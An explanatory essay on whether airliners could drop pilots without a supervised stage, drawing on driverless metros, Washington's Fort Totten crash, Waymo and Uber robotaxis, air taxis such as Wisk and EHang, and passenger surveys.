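Driverless metros run on their own track, in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences, with no road crossings. At most stations, a barrier separates the platform from the track, with sliding doors that open only when a train has stopped in line with them. International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025* reported that 85% of stations on automated lines had these doors. The doors make it hard for people to get onto the track, so much of the driver's lookout is unnecessary.

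The control system also has to track where every train is. On many older lines, engineers divided the track into sections and sent an electrical signal through the rails of each one. A train's wheels and axles connect the two rails and short out the signal, so it doesn't reach the receiver at the far end, and the system marks the section as occupied. A broken wire or a power cut also stops the signal. Most faults therefore make an empty section look occupied, which delays trains but doesn't endanger them. On newer lines, each train calculates its position and reports it by radio.

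Two systems share control of an automated train. Automatic train operation drives the train, accelerating, coasting and braking to a stop at the right mark. Automatic train protection calculates the maximum safe speed, given the train ahead, and applies the brakes if the train exceeds it. NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) explains that when a train in Washington stops receiving speed commands, its authorised speed becomes 0 mph and the protection system stops it, whether a person or a computer is driving.

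Separating the driving software from the protection system keeps the safety-critical part fairly small. As long as the protection system works, a driving software fault such as braking too late for a station or failing to start causes a delay. Engineers can concentrate their checking on the part that determines whether the track ahead is clear.

At a station, the train confirms that it has stopped in the right place and checks which side the platform is on. It then opens its doors, closes them after a set time, and leaves only if every door registers as shut. Staff in a control centre follow the trains on screens, talk to passengers over an intercom, and restart a stuck train or send someone to it.

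### Lines that never had drivers

Kobe's Port Island Line opened without drivers in 1981, followed by Lille's metro in northern France in 1983 and Paris Line 14 in 1998. Gérald Churchill headed Line 14 before managing the automation of Line 1 for RATP, the Paris operator. He wrote in *The automation of Paris subway line 1 contributes to on-going modernisation* (Churchill, 2012) that a new automatic line posed no particular challenge. Its designers can build straight platforms with platform doors from the start and test the trains for months before passengers board, and they have no existing drivers to replace.

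Honolulu opened a line of this kind in 2023. Its project director, Vance Tsuda, told the Associated Press that automation had caused no crashes or injuries. *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (McMurray, 2026) also reports his view that a partly automated railway is less safe than a fully automated one, because a person might overlook an open door and clear the train to leave. Three years on one line is weak evidence for this view, and Tsuda has an interest in defending his system. But his reasoning is sound, and it also applies to pilots who monitor autonomous aircraft.

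These openings give airlines a precedent for skipping the supervised stage, but the railways could skip it because they could test a complete, empty line in its final form. Airliners can't be tested that way because the airspace they use can't be cleared of other traffic.

### How Paris converted Line 1

Line 1 is the oldest and busiest line in the Paris metro. It carried 725,000 passengers a day when the first driverless trains entered service, according to Railway Technology's *Paris launches driverless trains on Metro Line 1*. RATP studied the conversion in 2003 and approved it in April 2004. The first driverless trains carried passengers on 3 November 2011, and RATP planned to replace the last trains with drivers by the end of 2012.

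RATP began talking to staff and unions in 2002, nine years before it took the first drivers out of their cabs. It signed an agreement with the unions in July 2004 and two more in December 2007, one on how the line and its stations would run and the other on driving jobs. The new jobs were mainly in customer service at stations and in local management. ITS International's *Paris metro world first inaugurated today* put the cost at €600 million, only 4% more than RATP would have had to invest anyway. The extra cost was low because much of the line's equipment was already due for replacement and RATP could move Line 1's fairly new trains to Line 4.

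Workers fitted 954 platform doors, mostly at night, on platforms about a century old. The doors created a new danger on curved platforms, where a passenger could get trapped between the closed platform doors and train doors. Churchill notes that on a conventional line the driver watches for this. RATP had to replace the driver's vigilance with an emergency bar that unlocks the doors from the track side and, at the sharply curved Bastille station, with laser sensors that detect a person in the gap. In January 2022, a passenger died after getting trapped in such a gap on Shanghai's Line 15. Staff had seen the problem but operated the door controls wrongly, which bypassed the detection and let the train leave.

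Drivers had been doing this part of the job without anyone having to specify it. An airline would have to find the equivalent tasks before its pilots left, by watching what crews do on ordinary flights.

### The system that Line 1's drivers had supervised

Line 1 had automatic driving, with a driver in the cab, from 1972. By 2011 its drivers had supervised automatic trains for nearly forty years. To make the line driverless, RATP replaced both the trains and the system that drove them, so those years were not a supervised stage for the equipment that later ran without drivers.

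According to Churchill, RATP chose Line 1 because it was the only line where all the equipment that the automatic system would replace had reached the end of its life. The new control system's specification came from driverless Line 14, with additions to cope with slippery rails on the above-ground stretch and to let trains start or end service anywhere along the line. The new trains also took their main driverless functions from Line 14, and had no driving cabs.

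The forty years of supervised running therefore tested equipment that RATP was about to scrap. The best evidence for the new system came from Line 14, where trains had run without drivers for thirteen years. That evidence was also easier to interpret, because no driver had been aboard to prevent accidents that the software would otherwise have caused.

RATP still learned about the line itself during the supervised years. It found that people on the track and obstructed doors caused 72% of Line 1's delays, which was a strong reason to install platform doors. An aircraft manufacturer could likewise learn much about weather, airports and controllers from supervised flights, even if it later replaced the software.

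Other lines have also replaced their systems. London fitted a new automatic driving system to the Victoria line but kept the drivers. In Paris, Line 14 received a new control system in February 2024, according to Siemens Mobility's *Renewal and extension of Line 14 in Paris*. METRO Magazine's *Siemens Mobility Celebrates Paris Metro Line 4 Automation* reports that driverless trains began carrying passengers on Line 4 in 2022, after trial runs without passengers, and that RATP gradually added more. Line 13 is the next to be automated. Railway Gazette reports that Siemens will supply its train control system, equipment for 66 trains and a renovated control centre, so the drivers there will also leave when the system they supervise is replaced.

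An airline could repeat this sequence without intending to. If it built up a good record over fifteen years of flying supervised aircraft, and the manufacturer then launched a new model with new flight software and no cockpit, that record would apply to the old model and not the new one.

### Nuremberg mixed driven and driverless trains

Nuremberg came closer to testing its automatic system with people on board before running it without drivers. Its U3 line opened in June 2008 with driverless trains, which shared 3.5 kilometres of track with trains on the older U2 line that still had drivers. Railway Technology reported that the project ran two years late, mainly because of the train control system.

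*U3 success helps automatisation for the second time around* (Müller, 2009) describes how the city's operator, VAG, then prepared to convert U2 to automatic operation. From August 2008, automatic trains ran along the whole line between 1 a.m. and 4 a.m. on up to five nights a week. They carried no passengers, and VAG drivers rode on board to intervene if necessary. By day, U3 was already carrying passengers with an attendant on every train. The plan also required a six-week trial before the supervisory authority would release U2 for automatic service. U2's first driverless passenger trains ran on 28 September 2009, and Railway Gazette reported a plan to automate the whole line by 2 January 2010.

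U3 made 67,750 trips and 575,800 station stops in its first six and a half months. The attendants and controllers found faults that the tests had missed or that had not been fixed. Some doors closed without the software registering it, and the system sometimes failed to set a train's route, so a controller had to set it by hand. Attendants could usually deal with a door fault so quickly that passengers noticed nothing. Staff can easily hide faults in this way from anyone who measures only delays. VAG evidently recorded the faults as well, because it corrected the settings.

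The whole sequence took about a year and a half from U3's opening, whereas some GoA2 lines have kept their drivers for decades. VAG could move quickly because a stuck door delays a train by only minutes and the protection system guards against collisions.

Müller, VAG's managing director, found it much harder to run driverless and driven trains on the same track than to run only one kind. Driven trains partly caused the driverless trains' delays. Nuremberg planned to finish the changeover on its U2 line in about three months. Airlines could face similar problems for much longer, because aircraft with and without pilots would share runways for decades.

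### Why most lines stopped at the driver's cab

The Victoria line has run automatic trains with a driver on board for 58 years. The driver watches the platform on screens, closes the doors and presses the buttons that start the train. The arrangement has lasted partly because automatic driving already lets trains run faster and closer together, so removing the driver adds comparatively little to the service. The railway also has to pay for platform doors, and often new trains, before it saves any wages.

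In the report covered by International Railway Journal, UITP found that a well-timed conversion can pay for itself within ten years, but that the timing depends on when the old signalling and trains wear out. A railway that misses that chance may wait decades for another. Some cities now plan for automation when they build a line. Bengaluru, for example, wants to start trials of fully automated trains on two lines in 2028, but NYOOOZ's *Bengaluru’s Pink and Yellow metro lines target driverless service in 2028* (2026) notes that passenger service without operators has to wait for platform doors, software and safety clearance.

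An airline would have a stronger reason than a metro to go on to remove its pilots, because automating flights with pilots still on board would not bring the gains in speed and capacity that a metro gets even when it keeps its drivers.

### Fort Totten

Washington's metro opened in 1976 with automatic driving and an operator in each cab. On the afternoon of 22 June 2009, train 112 on the Red Line stopped behind train 214 near Fort Totten station. The operator told passengers that there was a train ahead and that they would soon be moving. After 39 seconds the authorised speed returned to 55 mph, and train 112 accelerated into train 214, which was still ahead. The collision killed nine people, including the operator of train 112.

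The NTSB found that the track circuit under train 214 had failed to detect almost every train for five days. Other trains had passed through without a collision. Train 214 was moving slowly because its operator distrusted the automatic station stops and was driving by hand. When the circuit lost the train, it received no speed commands, and the system defaulted to 0 mph as designed. Stopping normally keeps a train safe, but train 214 stopped entirely inside the faulty section, where it was exposed because the system could no longer detect it.

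A bend and a fence hid train 214 from the operator of train 112 until late. She pressed the emergency brake, but the investigators concluded that she had not had time to stop. She had little reason to be suspicious earlier, because the system had probably stopped and restarted her train behind others many times. To explain her trust in the system, the NTSB cited the 1993 experiment in which Parasuraman's volunteers stopped checking a reliable gauge monitor. The control centre's displays were not detailed or quick enough to warn of a collision.

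Four years earlier, in 2005, a similar fault near Rosslyn station had led to near-collisions, and engineers wrote a better test for the circuits. None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about the test, which the investigators said would have exposed the Fort Totten fault. Counting near misses helps only if the organisation acts on them everywhere and keeps doing so.

### Washington's return to automatic driving

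After the crash, Washington switched to manual driving for fifteen years. Randy Clarke, who now runs the system, told McMurray that the fault had nothing to do with automatic driving. He is right, and manual driving did not remove the danger, because manually driven trains relied on the same circuits to keep them apart. The change may have reassured people, but the repairs to detection and testing made another such crash less likely.

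The regulator, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), allowed automatic driving to return on the Red Line on 9 December 2024. The Green and Yellow lines followed on 23 May 2025 (WMSC, *Single Tracking Automatic Train Operation Inspection*, 2025), and the remaining three on 15 June (Mass Transit, *WMATA begins automatic train operation on entire rail system*, 2025). Railway Age's *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines* reported that end-to-end Red Line journeys became eight minutes shorter.

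Trains also began to overshoot stations. By late January 2025 the Red Line had recorded 133 overruns, 119 of them in automatic mode, according to WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025). The GW Hatchet's *Metro expands weekend hours, automatic train operation* (2025) reports about 220 by April, compared with 144 on the entire network in 2023. The railway identified operators' use of two buttons as potential causes. One button stops the automatic driving and the other cancels a station stop. Managers told operators not to press the cancel button, and to press the other only if the train had lost its programmed stop or was still going too fast at a marker on the platform.

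The overruns are a rare measured example of trouble that supervisors may have caused by interfering with automation that would have worked without them. But the railway raised its speeds at the same time, which could also have caused the overruns. Pilots who had spent years flying by hand might well press buttons in the same way during the first months of a supervised stage, so an airline should probably not judge the software or the crews by those months.

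Like Joby's flights, automatic train driving in Washington has little record in difficult conditions. Operators take over in bad weather, during track work and when trains in both directions share a single track, according to WTOP's *Metro expanding full train automation to all lines for the first time*.

In April 2026 the railway's board backed a nearly $1 billion plan that includes platform barriers. The plan could let Red Line trains run with nobody in the cab as early as 2033, which would be 57 years after the system opened.

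### When driverless trains failed

The San Francisco Bay Area's BART system opened in September 1972 with automatic trains and an attendant in the cab. Three weeks later, a train approaching the last station, Fremont, sped up when it should have slowed down and ran off the end of the track. The NTSB traced the accident to a faulty crystal oscillator in the train's control equipment, which turned a low speed command into a high one. The attendant could not stop the train in time. BART also found that its track circuits sometimes failed to detect a train, and it later added a check that kept a section marked as occupied until the train appeared in the next one. Washington's Metro had no equivalent check at Fort Totten in 2009.

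In Osaka in 1993, a driverless train failed to brake at a terminus and hit the buffers, injuring 217 people. Investigators suspected a fault in the relays that passed on the brake command. In Yokohama on 1 June 2019, a driverless train on the Kanazawa Seaside Line left a terminus in the wrong direction and ran about 25 metres into the buffers, injuring more than a dozen passengers. Japan's transport safety investigators found a broken wire in the circuit that set the motors' direction. Without a new command, the motors kept their previous direction, but the station equipment had received confirmation that the train had changed direction. A driver would probably have noticed at once that the train was going backwards. The operator put drivers back aboard within days and resumed driverless service about three months later.

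Some of the worst accidents on automated lines happened after people took over. In Shanghai in 2011, a power failure disabled the signalling on Line 10, staff broke the rules while running trains manually, and a collision injured more than 280 people. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, a driver boarded a driverless train that had lost both its control computers, drove it the wrong way and hit another train, injuring 213. These accidents fit Bainbridge's argument about fading skills. Staff also have to drive when the protection system is least able to help. A remote supervisor who rarely flies would face the same difficulty.

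Changing the control system brings risks of its own. In Singapore in 2017, while the East-West Line was moving to new signalling, one train lost a safety feature as it passed a faulty circuit, and the train behind ran into it, injuring 38 people. In Hong Kong in 2019, a programming error in a replacement system caused two trains to collide during a test without passengers, and only the drivers were hurt.

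The barriers around the track can fail too. In Taichung, Taiwan, in May 2023, a construction crane fell across the line near a station, and a driverless train set off and hit it. An attendant had seen the danger but had no quick way to stop the train. The attendant contacted the control centre, where staff needed about 20 seconds to apply the emergency brakes remotely, which was too long.

### A vehicle that can stop and one that cannot

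A metro train travelling at 80 kilometres an hour can stop in about 20 seconds and 200 metres. Nearly every safety measure on a driverless line relies on this ability to stop. If the radio fails, a door opens or two computers produce different results, the protection system applies the brakes. Engineers call such a system fail-safe because it returns to a harmless state when something breaks.

An airliner in flight has no harmless state to fall back to. Levelling off is the right response to some emergencies but fatal in others. Even Emergency Autoland needs a runway within reach, and some twin-engine airliners are allowed to fly routes more than three hours from the nearest suitable airport. Flight software therefore has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after parts of it fail.

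Nuremberg's driverless line had an availability of 99%, which is a good result for a railway. If automation failed on 1% of the world's 40 million or so airline flights a year, about 1,100 flights a day would need another way to land. The comparison is inexact because the rail figure includes short delays of every kind. But it shows how much failure a railway can tolerate, and why a railway's record can't show that software is reliable enough for an aircraft.

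Rescuers can also reach a train. At Fort Totten, firefighters had to cut through fences, but the first medics arrived about 12 minutes after the collision, and all the survivors were freed within about an hour and a half. The operator of train 214 had called for the electric rail to be switched off and gone back to help the injured. John Samuelsen, the president of the Transport Workers Union, told McMurray that without staff aboard, passengers would have to evacuate themselves beside the electric rail. Clarke accepts that the railway will still need workers to respond to emergencies.

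Stopping is not always safe, even on a railway. In Daegu, South Korea, in 2003, an arsonist set fire to a train at a station, and a second train stopped alongside it. The fire killed 192 people, many of them on the second train. Still, a train that has to keep going usually needs only to reach the next station.

The comparison works better on the ground, where an aircraft can stop while taxiing or moving slowly on the runway. Airports could copy a lot from metros, including sensors that show which stretch of taxiway is occupied and an independent system that brakes an aircraft before it enters a runway in use. Rail safety depends on being able to stop. An aircraft loses that option near the decision speed, V1, when stopping becomes dangerous, and does not regain it until it lands.

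Some of these lessons apply even to aircraft, which can't stop mid-route as trains can. An operator should test the system that will run alone, as Nuremberg did, and find out what undocumented work its staff do, as Paris had to. It also needs a way to bring its staff back. Yokohama could return drivers to its trains within days because the trains still had controls for them. An airline could do the same with pilots only if its aircraft still had cockpits and its pilots had kept their skills, so removing the cockpit as well as the crew would be a much bigger step than removing the crew alone.

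## Robotaxis and air taxis that start with or without a human on board

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, is the best-documented case of removing human monitors from vehicles at scale. Its cars have to handle cyclists, roadworks and drunk drivers, unlike driverless metro trains, which run behind fences and platform doors. They give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

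### How Waymo took its drivers out

Google began its self-driving car project in 2009 with trained employees at the wheel, ready to take over. In 2013 it also let ordinary employees who agreed to watch the road commute in cars that drove themselves on freeways. Cameras recorded them putting on make-up, playing with their phones and falling asleep. The company gave up on cars that customers would have to supervise and left monitoring to trained staff.

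In late 2017 Waymo started tests near Phoenix, Arizona, with nobody in the driver's seat. It opened a paid service there a year later, at first with employees at the wheel, and in October 2020 it offered the public rides with no employee in the car. It then expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities one at a time. Waymo began driverless trips on freeways later than on city streets, carrying employees from early 2024 and paying passengers from November 2025.

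Waymo published its Phoenix record in 2020, covering 6.1 million miles with monitors and 65,000 without. It listed 47 collisions and minor contacts, of which 18 happened on the road. In the other 29 cases, a monitor took over, and engineers later found through simulation that there would have been a collision or contact otherwise.

By then Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on public roads. By the rule of three, even no fatalities over that distance could show only that the cars' fatality rate was less than about 14 times that of American drivers, who have one fatality per 92 million miles. Waymo therefore removed its monitors based on engineering judgement, simulation and data on less serious crashes, and collected most of its statistical evidence afterwards, from cars with nobody at the wheel.

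People still help the cars remotely. If a car can't determine which lane a row of cones has closed, it sends a question and camera images to a remote worker, who answers or suggests a path but doesn't steer. This works only if the car can wait for a reply. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and so many cars sent confirmation requests at once that the answers came late. Cars stood in the middle of junctions, and Waymo suspended the service. A line of thunderstorms could cause a similar surge of requests from a fleet of aircraft.

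### California's permits, forwards and backwards

Two California agencies control these steps. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may use public roads without a driver. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers in it and charge them.

| Stage | DMV permit | Commission permit | Fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with an employee at the wheel | Testing with a driver | Drivered pilot | No |
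| Trial with an empty driver's seat | Driverless testing | Driverless pilot | No |
| Commercial service without a driver | Deployment | Driverless deployment | Yes |

The commission can also allow fares while an employee is still at the wheel. Waymo received its driverless testing permit in October 2018 but could not charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until August 2023.

The state can also return a company to an earlier stage. In October 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along a street. Cruise kept its permit to test with drivers.

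On 11 November 2026, the California DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit. Three of the company's cars had entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Another had tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The DMV called the incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety". Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and a round of corrections, which evidently had not solved the problem. After the November restriction, Waymo stopped its freeway rides in other states too. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

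The order bars driverless driving and testing on freeways, but Waymo told EconoTimes that tests with trained specialists would continue (*Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*, 2026). California has in effect returned Waymo to the supervised stage on freeways and left its city service unchanged. As with Yokohama's trains, this was possible because the cars still have their controls and the company still employs people to use them. An aviation regulator could likewise bring pilots back only for flights in icing conditions.

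### What 270 million miles show

In November 2026 Waymo reported that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June. Waymo made the comparison itself, including the choice of benchmark. The result depends on how well that benchmark matches the streets its cars use, and on Waymo's estimate of how many human crashes never reach a police report. Waymo employees also wrote an earlier version, covering 56.7 million miles, which appeared in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles. The gap is wide enough that Waymo's cars would probably still compare favorably under a considerably different benchmark.

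The difference is also far too large to be chance. If human drivers on the same streets had three injury crashes per million miles, they would have about 810 over Waymo's total distance, and an 82% reduction would leave about 146. Random variation in a count of that size is around 8%. Deaths are much harder to compare, because human drivers would cause only about three in 270 million miles.

The freeway incidents would hardly affect these totals, because Waymo says none of them led to a collision or an injury. A company can have an excellent average safety record and still have a serious fault in one uncommon situation. The DMV acted on the near misses without waiting for a car to hit a road worker.

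Recalls also reveal such faults. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reported two more recalls at the end of November, one of which still had no fix.

### The death in Tempe

Uber's test programme failed during its supervised stage. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its modified Volvos killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat at the wheel to monitor the software.

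The NTSB found that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a crash was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay at that point, to stop the car braking hard for false alarms, and had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

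The operator had been watching a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They gave her failure to monitor as the probable cause but also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and inadequate measures against complacency. A few months earlier, Uber had cut each car's crew from two people to one. A camera recorded the operators, but managers rarely looked at the recordings.

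This crash is a better argument against substituting a monitor for other protections than against using monitors at all. Uber had removed the second operator and disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, so the only safeguard against software known for false alarms was one person, whose attention nobody checked. Opponents of a supervised stage cite the crash as evidence that human monitors don't work, but an empty car running that software would also have killed Herzberg.

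### When customers do the monitoring

Tesla sells its driving software to car owners, who must watch the road and take over when the software goes wrong, an approach Google abandoned in 2013. This gives Tesla billions of supervised miles at almost no cost in wages, but the monitors are members of the public with no training or supervisor. In October 2025 the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the software had run red lights and broken other traffic laws.

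Tesla's own taxi service is closer to Waymo's. It began in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and in January 2026 it started carrying some passengers there without one. Private Tesla owners still had to supervise their cars.

Waymo had reached that point more than five years earlier, after a tiny fraction of the distance. Waymo also maps its cities in detail and uses lidar and radar, while Tesla relies on cameras, but a lack of supervised miles evidently did not hold Tesla back. Aviation's supervised stage would have professional monitors, as Waymo's did, but Uber's operator was also a paid employee.

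### Air taxis

Makers of air taxis, small electric aircraft that take off vertically, disagree about whether to start with a pilot on board. Joby and Archer will, and the helicopter magazine Vertical reported that Joby expects to move to autonomous flight over time. Both companies' pilots will fly the aircraft rather than monitor software that flies it. Thousands of such flights would test the batteries, rotors and landing sites, but not the software that might replace the pilot, unless the companies also ran that software in the background without letting it control the aircraft. Joby is developing that software separately, in its Cessna Caravan airplane.

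Wisk chose to certify its aircraft without a pilot from the start. According to Flying Magazine's *Boeing Autonomous Air Taxi Unit Wisk Aero Acquired by Archer* (2026), its Generation 6 aircraft carries up to four passengers and has no cockpit or pilot controls. Each supervisor on the ground would oversee three aircraft at first and perhaps ten or more later. In Aviation Week's *Wisk Aero Exec Describes Autonomy First Approach*, Jonathan Lovegren, Wisk's chief of autonomy, said supervisors might approve takeoffs and follow the weather but could never fly an aircraft by hand, even in an emergency. If a critical system failed, the aircraft would begin an automatic landing without waiting for anyone.

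In July 2026, Wisk and NASA simulated one supervisor handling three aircraft among ordinary traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area. They measured response times, delays and workload, among other things, but announced no results (Ryan, 2026, *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*). The hardest case would be a problem that affects all three aircraft at once.

The Chinese company EHang has gone furthest with air taxis that have no pilot on board. Its two-seat EH216-S has no pilot's seat. China's aviation regulator certified the design in 2023 and licensed the first operators to carry passengers in it in March 2025. Dawan News (大皖新闻, 2026) visited one of them, Hey Airlines, at a park in Hefei, where the aircraft fly a fixed sightseeing route and land where they started. In August 2026 the seats were still only for invited customers and journalists. Jiang Chuanjin,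 a director of the operator, said the certificates prove that the aircraft meets its design, but nobody had run such flights commercially before, so the company had to work out training, insurance, maintenance and emergency plans from scratch.

The number of flights is uncertain. Dawan News reported more than 3,000 for Hefei and Guangzhou together, and a month later *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (Yan, 2026) reported an EHang executive's figure of over 5,000 for Hefei alone. If each of 5,000 flights lasted ten minutes, they would total about 830 hours. With no failures, those hours would show a failure rate below one in 280 hours, about the same limit that Joby's Caravan record could show.

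| Company | Who flies at launch | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Joby | Pilot aboard | No FAA type certificate; first passengers planned for 2027 |
| Archer | Pilot aboard | No FAA type certificate; first passengers planned for 2027 |
| Wisk | Software, with one supervisor for three aircraft | Testing prototypes; part of Archer since 1 December |
| EHang | Software, with staff in a control centre | Certified in China; trial flights for invited guests |

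Starting with a pilot on board has not brought Joby or Archer to market quickly. Joby once aimed to carry passengers in 2024, but AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) records that no air taxi of this kind had an FAA type certificate by December. Both companies have pushed their first passenger operations to 2027, as Ryan (2026) reported in *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*. Joby's planned service in Dubai is also waiting for certification, although the city has approved the landing sites for its first route, as Browning (2026) reported in *Dubai certifies second vertiport for Joby air taxi service*.

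Wisk's future is less clear. The company, which led American efforts to skip the onboard pilot, had aimed for passenger service by 2030, but it now belongs to Archer, which is starting with pilots on board. Archer's chief executive, Adam Goldstein, told analysts in August that Archer would put Wisk's technology into its drones first and into air taxis "when the FAA is ready to certify autonomy". Aerospace America's *Archer to explore how to incorporate Wisk’s autonomous flight tech, CEO says* noted that he did not mention the Gen 6.

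Boeing sold Wisk to Archer but keeps the right to use Wisk's autonomy technology in commercial aircraft. According to AIN's *Archer Completes Acquisition of Boeing’s Wisk, Insitu, and SkyGrid* (2026), Wisk's former chief executive, Brian Yutko, now runs product development for Boeing's airliners and has joined Archer's board. Some of Wisk's work may therefore reach airliners even if its Gen 6 never carries a passenger.

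### The case for skipping the supervised stage

Acubed, Airbus's Silicon Valley research unit, made this case most fully for Vahana, a pilotless air taxi that Airbus tested until 2019. In *Why Direct to Autonomy*, Acubed argued that a safety pilot would be there only for very obscure events, which people handle worst after long periods of quiet. Aircraft meet far fewer hazards than cars, so their monitors would pay even less attention than Uber's operator did. Lovegren similarly said that asking supervisors to step in during an emergency "introduces more risk". Research on vigilance supports their claims about attention, but a monitor who catches only half of the software's failures is still worth having while those failures are common.

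Cost is another reason to start without a pilot, because an aircraft with a monitoring pilot needs controls, displays and a safe way to hand over, all of which the developer later throws away. Lovegren argued that a company can't just switch off the pilot's controls, because an aircraft without a pilot is "a completely different certificate". Waymo more or less did this with ordinary cars, leaving the steering wheel in place, but aviation rules assume a pilot in many more places than road rules assume a driver. Removing the pilot also saves proportionally more on a small aircraft. A pilot takes one of the five seats in Archer's Midnight, while two pilots take up very little of the space on an airliner with 300 passengers.

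Acubed's alternative to a human monitor was to restrict where the aircraft flies. The developer picks a few short routes with controlled landing sites, tests the software thoroughly on those, and adds more routes as it gains experience. EHang's loop over a park is an extreme example. The method is sound and can be combined with monitoring, as Waymo did. It suits airliners badly, though, because an airline that flew only short routes in good weather would have little business.

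Wisk also plans to use a pilot in some of its testing. A helicopter with a pilot aboard will test the sensors at its new landing pad in Hollister, California, before the Gen 6 uses the site, according to AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026). Because the Gen 6 has no pilot on board, more depends on checking its software beforehand. A former engineering manager alleges in a lawsuit that Wisk dismissed her for reporting that its software had failed required verification steps. AIN's *Archer To Acquire Wisk, Insitu, and SkyGrid from Boeing* (2026) reports that Wisk declined to comment, and no court had ruled on the claim.

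Reliable Robotics prefers to keep a test pilot aboard while it develops its cargo aircraft. Its chief executive, Robert Rose, told NBAA, the American business aviation association, that a prototype may fail on one mission in 100, while a certified system may fail once in 100 million hours. An aircraft whose software is still close to the prototype's failure rate needs to fly either with a pilot or with nobody on board. Makers of small aircraft can choose to fly with nobody on board, because a crash in open country would lose them only a prototype and some time. Few manufacturers would take the same risk with an aircraft as large and expensive as an A350.

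### Where the comparison with airliners breaks down

A robotaxi in difficulty can usually stop at the side of the road, though pulling over is sometimes the wrong choice. In 2023, the Cruise car stopped after hitting the pedestrian, then dragged her about six metres when it tried to pull over. Stopping is still right often enough that Waymo designs its service around it, including its remote support, whose workers can take half a minute to answer. Lovegren's supervisors could not rely on a vehicle being able to stop, so Wisk's aircraft has to start its emergency landing by itself.

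Road crashes are also common enough that Waymo can tell within months whether a change has made its cars safer. At an average of 20 mph, Waymo's 270 million miles took about 13.5 million hours. In the earlier example, its cars had about 146 injury crashes in that time. The world's airlines would have had one or two fatal accidents in the same number of flight hours.

A fatal car crash usually kills one or two people. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Uber stopped testing for months, but its competitors hardly slowed. A pilotless airliner crash that killed 300 people would cause as many deaths as about 28 billion miles of American driving, roughly a hundred times the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. Waymo could remove its monitors before gathering most of its evidence because its early mistakes were likely to do limited harm.

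## Whether passengers would accept a cockpit without pilots

Waymo could fill its first driverless cars with people who were keen to try them. An airline has to sell most of the seats on every flight, including to families and nervous flyers, so it needs much broader acceptance. Alexander Feldman, Boeing's president for Southeast Asia, said that even for single-pilot flights, "the psychological barriers are probably harder than the technological barriers" (Fortune, 2022).

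### What people tell pollsters

In the best-known survey, the investment bank UBS asked 8,000 people about pilotless flights in 2017. Only 17% said they would be likely to take one, according to the World Economic Forum's *Your airplane could soon be flying itself*. Half would not buy a ticket even if it were cheaper. IBTimes UK reported that willingness was higher among younger people, at 27% of those aged 18 to 24 and 31% of those aged 25 to 34. UBS hoped they would stay open to the idea as they got older.

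A 2019 survey of 22,041 adults in 11 markets seems to contradict this, as 70% felt ready to fly in an autonomous aircraft in their lifetime (Gavine, 2019). Ansys, which sells simulation software to engineers, paid for the survey. Respondents could also agree to "in their lifetime" with a flight in mind that may be forty years away and that others will have tried first. When asked about the next ten years, 58% were willing.

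Unions paid for two of the more recent surveys. One was by the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) and was publicised by ALPA (2024). ALPA commissioned the other, which its president described in Fortune (2024). *Future Flight Survey 2024* (Cotton, Gosschalk and colleagues, 2024) asked a representative sample of British adults about air taxis. *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* (2025), a study from Kingston University in London, asked about airliners but recruited people through social media.

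| Survey | Who answered | Who paid for or ran it | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITF, reported by ALPA | People worldwide | Transport unions | Comfortable on a plane with no pilot aboard? | 76% would not be |
| ALPA, reported in Fortune | US adults | Pilots' union | Would remotely operated planes make you feel less safe? | Nearly 80% said yes |
| Cotton and colleagues | 3,279 UK adults | British public research money | More or less likely to fly in an air taxi with no pilot? | 62% less likely, 9% more likely |
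| *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* | 312 passengers, 93% of them aged 18 to 34 | Kingston University | Would you board a pilotless aircraft? | 23% would, 61% were unlikely to |

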